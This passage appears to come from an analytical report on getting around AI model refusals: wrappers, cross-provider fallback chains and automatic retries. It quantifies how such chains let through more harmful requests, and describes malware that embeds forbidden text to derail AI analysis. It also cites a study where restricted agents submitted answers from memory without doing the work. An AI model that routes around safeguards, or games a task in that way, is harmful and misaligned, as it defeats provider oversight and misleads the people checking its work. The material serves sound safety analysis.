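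The easiest test is to resend saved requests without the workaround. If a wrapper strips Git identifiers because they set off Sonnet 4.5's filters, the team can send the current model requests that those filters wrongly stopped, with the identifiers left in. If the model answers all 300, the true refusal rate for such requests is probably below 1%, because with no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*. At that rate, if these requests make up 2% of traffic, removing the wrapper would cause refusals in less than 0.02% of all requests.

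The saved requests are all ones the old model wrongly refused, so testing on them can't show whether the new model wrongly refuses others. The team should also switch the workaround off for a small share of live traffic, such as 5% for a week, and compare refusals and complaints with those in the rest. It should keep each conversation in one group, because a refusal early in a conversation can affect later answers.

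If the results are good, the owner turns the workaround off for everyone but leaves the code in place for a month. If refusals stay low, the owner then deletes the code, its settings and any alerts that depend on it.

### A yearly estimate in engineer hours

This estimate is illustrative, and all its figures are assumed rather than measured. It covers upkeep once the workaround is in use, but not building the workaround, paying for the model or running a server.

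The number of model changes is the easiest assumption to check. Anthropic launched 12 generally available models between February and November 2026, including five in the Opus line and three each in the Sonnet and Fable lines. A team that follows one line might therefore change its main model about four times a year. The fallback chain has two backup models that each change twice a year, and the fine-tuning team changes its base model twice a year.

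| Task (times a year × hours each) | Wrapper | Fallback chain | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing models | 4 × 6 = 24 | 8 × 6 = 48 | 2 × 80 = 160 |
| Monthly test runs | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 × 3 = 36 |
| Upgrading the API, gateway or serving software | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| Fixing unexpected failures | 1 × 8 = 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Switch-off tests | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
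| Total hours | 60 | 112 | 252 |

The six hours for a model change cover running the test set, reading the replies that changed and adjusting prompts or settings. The 80 hours for a fine-tuned model also cover collecting new false refusals, writing new pairs, training and checking the result.

The total for fine-tuning depends mostly on those 80 hours. If the team changes its base model once a year and the change takes only 40 hours, the total falls to 132 hours. With three changes of 120 hours each, it rises to 452. Using Anthropic's default routing instead of two named backup models would cut about 24 hours from the chain's total, but users might then get answers from a model the team has never tested.

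At an assumed $100 an hour, maintaining the fallback chain costs $11,200 a year. In the earlier example with 100,000 requests a day, fallback rescued 1,600 answers a day, so maintenance adds about 1.9 cents to each, slightly less than the 2.25 cents for the Opus 4.8 answer itself. A product with 1,000 requests a day and the same refusal rates rescues only 16 answers a day, so maintenance adds $1.92 to each. For a product of that size, it may be cheaper to show users the refusal and let them rephrase the request.

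## What routing around refusals does to safety

A fallback chain refuses a request only if every model in it refuses. Adding a model can therefore lower the chain's refusal rate but never raise it, for harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

### The refusal rate of a chain

Suppose a developer sends everything Claude Opus 5 declines to GPT-5.6 Sol. Jordan didn't test such a chain, but the rates for the separate models limit what it could refuse. Let *a* be the share of requests that Opus 5 refuses, including its classifier stops, *b* the share that Sol refuses and *c* the share that the chain refuses. The chain refuses only what both models refuse, so *c* can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*. A request gets through if either model lets it through, so at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of all requests do, and the chain refuses at least the rest:

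max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

On HarmBench's harmful requests, Opus 5 and its classifier declined 94.3% and Sol refused 71.2%. The chain refuses a request only if both do, so it would refuse between 65.5% (0.943 + 0.712 − 1) and 71.2%. It would let through between 28.8% and 34.5%, five or six times the 5.7% that Opus 5 and its classifier let through.

The developer gets fewer false refusals. The two models refused 28.7% and 26.3% of FalseReject's benign requests, so the chain would refuse at most 26.3%, or 7.5% if the refusals were independent. The table applies the same calculation to other collections in Jordan's screen. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench contain harmful requests, and the PHTest prompts are ones its makers labelled controversial.

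| Collection | Opus 5 | Sol | Chain | Chain, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful) | 94.3% | 71.2% | 65.5–71.2% | 67.1% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 97.1% | 82.1% | 79.2–82.1% | 79.7% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful) | 89.7% | 70.1% | 59.8–70.1% | 62.9% |
| PHTest (controversial) | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0–4.4% | 0.7% |
| FalseReject (benign) | 28.7% | 26.3% | 0–26.3% | 7.5% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (benign) | 23.6% | 9.9% | 0–9.9% | 2.3% |

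The figures that assume independent refusals are probably too optimistic for benign requests, because models tend to refuse the same things, and a fallback chain can't help when every model in it refuses. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, repeating each task nine times. OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards interrupted 98 trials, all on just 16 tasks. Both companies' safeguards interrupted one task about a secret in vulnerable software, and every Claude model in the test refused a protein-design task.

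The figures for harmful requests may be too pessimistic because they leave out Sol's classifier stops. There were 146 stops across the whole screen, but Jordan doesn't break them down by collection. For 55 of HarmBench's 191 prompts, Sol wrote no reply that the judges agreed was a refusal. If its classifier had stopped all 55, the chain would refuse 94.3%, the same as Opus 5 alone. Including the stops could also raise the chain's maximum on FalseReject to 28.7%. Not every request that gets through produces dangerous help, since Jordan's refusal rates exclude partial answers, requests for clarification and replies on which the judges disagreed.

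The choice of second model matters a great deal. This table shows what Jordan's rates imply for each model as a fallback for Opus 5:

| Fallback for Opus 5 | Chain's refusals on HarmBench | Chain's refusals on FalseReject |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.7–94.3% | At most 28.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.5–94.2% | At most 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9–91.6% | At most 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5–82.2% | At most 15.2% |
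| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5–71.2% | At most 26.3% |

On these numbers, Gemini 3 Flash is a better fallback than Sol on both measures, unless the difference is made up by the times Sol's classifier stopped a response, which weren't counted. A developer who compares only how often each model answers would miss this.

A long fallback chain across many providers can end up refusing almost nothing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design prompts, with targets ranging from ordinary human proteins to proteins from dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. A chain that included the most permissive model would refuse at most 0.1% of these prompts, however strict the other models were. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse, but three models did not refuse them.

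The same study suggests choosing models by Youden's *J*, which here is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. *J* is more informative than the refusal rate, but a high score doesn't prove good judgement, because some work on dangerous proteins is legitimate. Weidener and colleagues also found that half of the 18 frontier models sometimes hedged on risky prompts and then helped anyway, which a count of refusals would not show.

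Standing instructions can also change how often a model refuses. In a smaller test with four alternative sets of instructions, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A developer therefore needs to test the fallback model with the product's own instructions.

Retrying the same model can have a similar effect to adding another one. When OpenAI's safeguards cut off GPT-5.6 Sol on a security task, the Codex command-line tool automatically reconnected and tried again. The work resumed and ran to the end in 25 of the 43 affected trials. Davidovich and colleagues describe the flagging as random because identical attempts sometimes went through. If a safeguard stops a prohibited request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 73% chance of stopping all three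 of three attempts (0.9³). Jordan's written refusals were much more stable, so this risk seems greater with classifiers that interrupt long agent runs.

### Fallback models chosen by the provider

Anthropic's built-in fallback also answers requests that the original model declined, but it doesn't search for a model that will comply. Anthropic says it matches each model's safeguards to its capability, and that a flagged request may go to a less capable model.

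If this works as intended, a harmful request that gets past the weaker model's safeguards gets less capable help. When a developer instead falls back to another company's model, nothing ensures that that model's safeguards suit its capability, and it might be as capable as the first model but less strict.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how often the provider's version is used by running Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's fallback switched on. Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of all requests. It gave at least one answer in 27.6% of the 801 trials, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic reported for the same tasks. A refusal ended only seven trials. Provider-chosen fallback can therefore let nearly all interrupted work continue, at least on a general programming test, without sending anything to another company. The experiment doesn't show how much harm this fallback prevents, because the tasks were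 ordinary benchmark problems rather than attacks.

Automatic fallback is vulnerable when attackers can choose what a model reads. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes malware whose maker added text about nuclear and biological weapons to a part of the file that never runs. The text appears intended to make AI analysis tools refuse or lose track. With automatic fallback, the same trick could shift the analysis to a less capable model. A tool that reads hostile files should keep their contents clearly separate from its instructions and treat an unexpected refusal as a warning about the file.

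### What a developer loses by leaving the provider

The most visible loss is the provider's classifiers. When someone finds a way past a classifier, the provider can update it for every customer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in July. A company running its own model has to learn of the new technique and write its own defence.

Monitoring across accounts may matter more, because it can catch misuse that refusals miss. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had persuaded the model to help, but Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts, and contacted victims and the authorities.

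When a developer spreads requests over several providers, each provider sees only the requests sent to it. If the last model in the chain runs on the developer's own server, no outside company sees the requests that model handles. Someone could also divide a task between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that pairs of models from that time produced vulnerable code more often than either model did alone. The chain calculation above doesn't capture this because it treats every request as a complete task.

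Bans also become much less effective. If a provider cuts off a suspicious user and the product automatically sends that user's requests elsewhere, the user may not notice. After a ban or a security warning, the developer has to stop the fallback for that user until someone has investigated.

A provider that finds an attack can also warn other organisations. A developer who finds misuse on a private server can report it, but cannot see other companies' traffic and so may not recognise a wider campaign.

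### Do safeguards hurt defenders more than attackers?

In *The safety penalty*, from Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, David Bianco argues that the providers most security teams depend on make their safeguards stricter as their models get better at security work. Attackers can avoid these safeguards by choosing an open-weight model that refuses less or one that has been modified not to refuse. Bianco once thought the better reasoning of hosted models was worth the restrictions. He now believes open-weight models have closed most of the gap, so defenders accept restrictions "without getting a capability edge in return".

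His remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. In Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, published two days later, he writes that security teams should still put safeguards in the software that runs their agents, adapt them to the threats they face and be able to lift specific ones temporarily with authorisation. He accepts that software should pass a refusal to a person, but warns that the delay could give an attacker time to finish the attack.

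The incident at Hugging Face is his main example. Cisco Talos says that having to switch models delayed the response, while Hugging Face stresses that its AI analysis matched the attacker's speed. Both can be true, since Hugging Face lost time on the blocked requests and then worked quickly with GLM-5.2.

The burden depends on the work. In the student defence contest that Campbell and colleagues studied, older models refused 12.2% of requests. Scale Labs, which published a summary of the study, says the share of unhelpful replies is higher counting answers too poor to act on. Safeguards had much less effect on the general tasks in *Permission Denied*. In the unrestricted version of the test, they caused 18 failures in 1,335 trials (1.3%) of the five models that were interrupted at all. Most programmers will therefore rarely notice the safeguards, but a malware analyst may run into them every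 day.

Providers argue that limits on the strongest models deny attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. An attacker who moves to an open-weight model gets a less capable assistant. One who stays has to get past the classifiers without attracting attention and pay for some of the refused attempts. The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports this argument, because OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards from the model responsible.

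*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology services company WWT, concedes that the incident shows why refusals exist, but argues that blanket refusals on hosted models stop few determined attackers and reliably hinder defenders. WWT and Cisco both sell security products and services, so neither is neutral, but the providers also have an interest in keeping customers on their own models.

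### How much does the capability lag matter?

Both sides can accept the institutes' estimates that open-weight models trail by roughly four to seven months in cybersecurity and still disagree about how much the lag helps defenders, since it helps only if they use the extra time.

Suppose a restricted model can find a flaw in widely used software in January, and open-weight models can find it in June. If defenders find the flaw and install a fix everywhere by April, it is gone before attackers can find it with open-weight models. If installing the fix takes until September, attackers have three months to exploit the flaw. Restricting the model doesn't help in either case unless defenders get access to it first.

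False refusals also shrink the lead that defenders can use. If a classifier regularly moves a defender's work from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the defender's lead depends on how far Opus 4.8 is ahead of the best open-weight model. In CAISI's July tests, Opus 4.8 was still well ahead of GLM-5.2 at building exploits, which counts against Bianco's claim that defenders no longer get an edge. But those tests ran without Opus 4.8's external safeguards, and a defender whose request is refused again gets no benefit from the higher score.

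The lag probably matters most against attackers with moderate skill, who depend on the model to do what they can't. A well-funded group may be able to make up for a weaker model with experts and more computing power. Neither CAISI's scores nor the institutes' lag estimates measure how much a given group would gain.

### Do attackers already use open-weight models?

In November 2025, Google reported that malware used by a group linked to Russian military intelligence prompted an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for it. The malicious GitHub projects that 10a Labs counted also suggest that attackers use open-weight models, although a project on GitHub isn't an attack.

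Other attackers have kept using hosted models. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 could have chosen an open-weight model, and presumably thought Claude worth the risk of detection. Cisco Talos claims that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, but gives no source.

It is hard to tell whether attackers more often use hosted models or run models on their own computers, because published cases overrepresent hosted models. Providers find and publish misuse of the models they host. When an attacker runs a model locally, there is no account to inspect, and the misuse may become known only if investigators recover the attacker's files.

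Even if many attackers have switched, the safeguards may still be useful, because they might have pushed those attackers to weaker models. Bianco's argument holds only if the weaker models are good enough for what these attackers want to do, which seems likely for common fraud and simple malware. The case for restrictions is stronger for attacks that only the best models can carry out.

### Does verified access reach the people who need it?

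Verified access would resolve most of this disagreement if it gave defenders, and only defenders, the strongest models with fewer restrictions. In practice, the programmes leave out some users, such as individual researchers who need help with exploit development and companies whose customers write their own prompts.

*Permission Denied* describes trials by a legitimate team that hadn't applied for verified access. OpenAI's safeguards interrupted 43 of the 801 GPT-5.6 Sol trials, with a notice about Trusted Access for Cyber. On Opus 5, 38 trials ended with a message naming Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The researchers didn't repeat the tasks with verified accounts, so their results don't show how many interruptions approval would have prevented.

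Refusals are a particular problem in emergencies. SANS, a security training organisation, advises teams to have a tested fallback model rather than rely on an exception process. Government restrictions can also take models away from defenders who already had access. SANS argues that the June export directive, which barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, hurt defenders.

Judging the programmes would require data on how many defenders apply, how many get approval and how long they wait, broken down by country and size of organisation. Data on how often approved users still meet false refusals and how often providers discover that they approved an attacker would also help. A low rejection rate alone wouldn't mean much, since people who expect to fail or can't wait may never apply.

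### What should replace the provider's safeguards

A developer who routes around refusals takes over part of the provider's job and should start with a written policy. It needs to say which refused requests may go to another model, who may send them and which models may answer. *RADE* (2026) proposes routing requests partly by how severe a failure would be, not only by how good the answer is likely to be. Following that idea, a policy might include these rules:

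| Refused request | Where it may go | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a violent scene in a novel | Another provider's model | None beyond normal logging |
| Explaining malware found on the company's own systems | A self-hosted model | Named security staff only, no internet access |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | Only the original provider's recommended fallback | An expert reviews each case |
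| Anything the policy doesn't cover | Nowhere until a person decides | The user sees that the request is waiting |

The next step is a check between the refusal and the second model. A judge model or a trained reviewer compares the request with the policy and forwards it only if the policy allows it. They need the user's original wording, because a wrapper that rewords the request could remove what made it dangerous.

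The earlier product receives 100,000 requests a day, and its main model refuses 2,000 of them. As in the earlier billing and security example, 26% of the refusals are false, so 520 of the refused requests are permitted and 1,480 are prohibited. Suppose the second model, from another company, would refuse 40% of the permitted requests and 70% of the prohibited ones. The check passes 90% of permitted requests and 10% of prohibited ones.

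| Arrangement | Permitted requests answered | Prohibited requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback without a check | 312 | 444 |
| Fallback with a check | 281 | 44 |

Without the check, the fallback model answers more prohibited requests than permitted ones. The check prevents 400 answers to prohibited requests a day, but it also blocks 31 answers to permitted ones. The rates behind these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the check and the fallback model make independent mistakes. If the fallback model answered every prohibited request that the check wrongly passed, it would answer 148.

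*RADE* adds that software should still be able to hand a case to a stronger model or a person after generating an answer, because a request can look simple until the evidence conflicts or a later check finds a problem. When a refused request goes to a second model, this means checking that model's answer as well as the request. A harmless-looking question about a log file could produce a working attack script, which a check of the question alone would miss.

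Limits on users should make it hard to test the chain repeatedly. The developer can require people to sign in before they use the fallback, give each person a daily allowance and suspend fallback for anyone who is refused many times on prohibited subjects. Allowances should be higher for staff whose jobs often trigger refusals, or the limit will mainly hurt the people the fallback is meant to help.

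For agents, the operating system should enforce the limits, since a model may ignore an instruction. Davidovich and colleagues did this in three ways. A proxy allowed connections only to approved internet addresses, the file system was read-only outside a small workspace, and the agent ran as a user without administrator rights. Any program the agent started had the same limits. Each run started only after a test confirmed that the restrictions were active.

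The log should record the original request, the reason for the refusal, the result of the check, the model that answered and any tools it used. Because the log may contain dangerous material or customers' secrets, only a few people should be able to read it. Someone also has to know whom to tell, inside and outside the company, when the log shows a real attack.

Human reviewers should look at requests that one model refused and another answered, because misuse is far more common there than in ordinary traffic. In the example with a check, 44 of the 325 fallback answers were to prohibited requests. A random sample of 20 of the 325 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 44, compared with less than 1% for a random sample of 20 from all 100,000 requests.

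### How well the replacements work

The costs of these measures are better known than their benefits. When Davidovich and colleagues applied all their limits to agents, every model solved fewer tasks and cost more to run:

| Model | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |

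Most of the decline in Luna's success rate came from removing administrator rights, which lowered it from 71.9% to 56.6%. Adding the network and file limits lowered it to 53.9%. Seven of the 89 tasks required something that the strictest policy forbade, so part of the decline came from the limits working as intended. The researchers also found a few faulty tests that rejected valid solutions. They tried each task only three times per setting, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

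The limits didn't noticeably increase how often the providers' safeguards interrupted trials. The safeguards interrupted 28 trials without limits and 29 with the strictest ones, even though an agent that keeps running into restrictions might look suspicious. A company can therefore restrict its agents without necessarily causing more false refusals.

Restricted agents sometimes submitted correct answers without doing the work. In one trial, the task was to count the tokens in a dataset. The network limit blocked the download, but the model submitted exactly the right number, probably from memory, and passed. There were 13 passing trials of this kind. A reviewer who reads only the final answer would miss them, so the log has to show whether the agent did the work.

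Replacement safeguards can also reintroduce false refusals. Davidovich and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a test in which some defences against malicious instructions stopped most attacks but also blocked much legitimate work. Developers therefore have to measure false refusals by the new checks as they would the provider's.

*Permission Denied* measures the downsides of limits but not how many attacks they stop, and *RADE* presents a design rather than test results. Until there is better evidence, a developer can test the whole chain, with every check and limit switched on, on a fixed set of permitted and prohibited requests. If the chain answers more prohibited requests than the original model did alone, the team has to decide whether the extra permitted answers justify that. They may well do so for editing fiction, but in dangerous biology, wrongly answering one prohibited request could outweigh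 any number of extra permitted answers.
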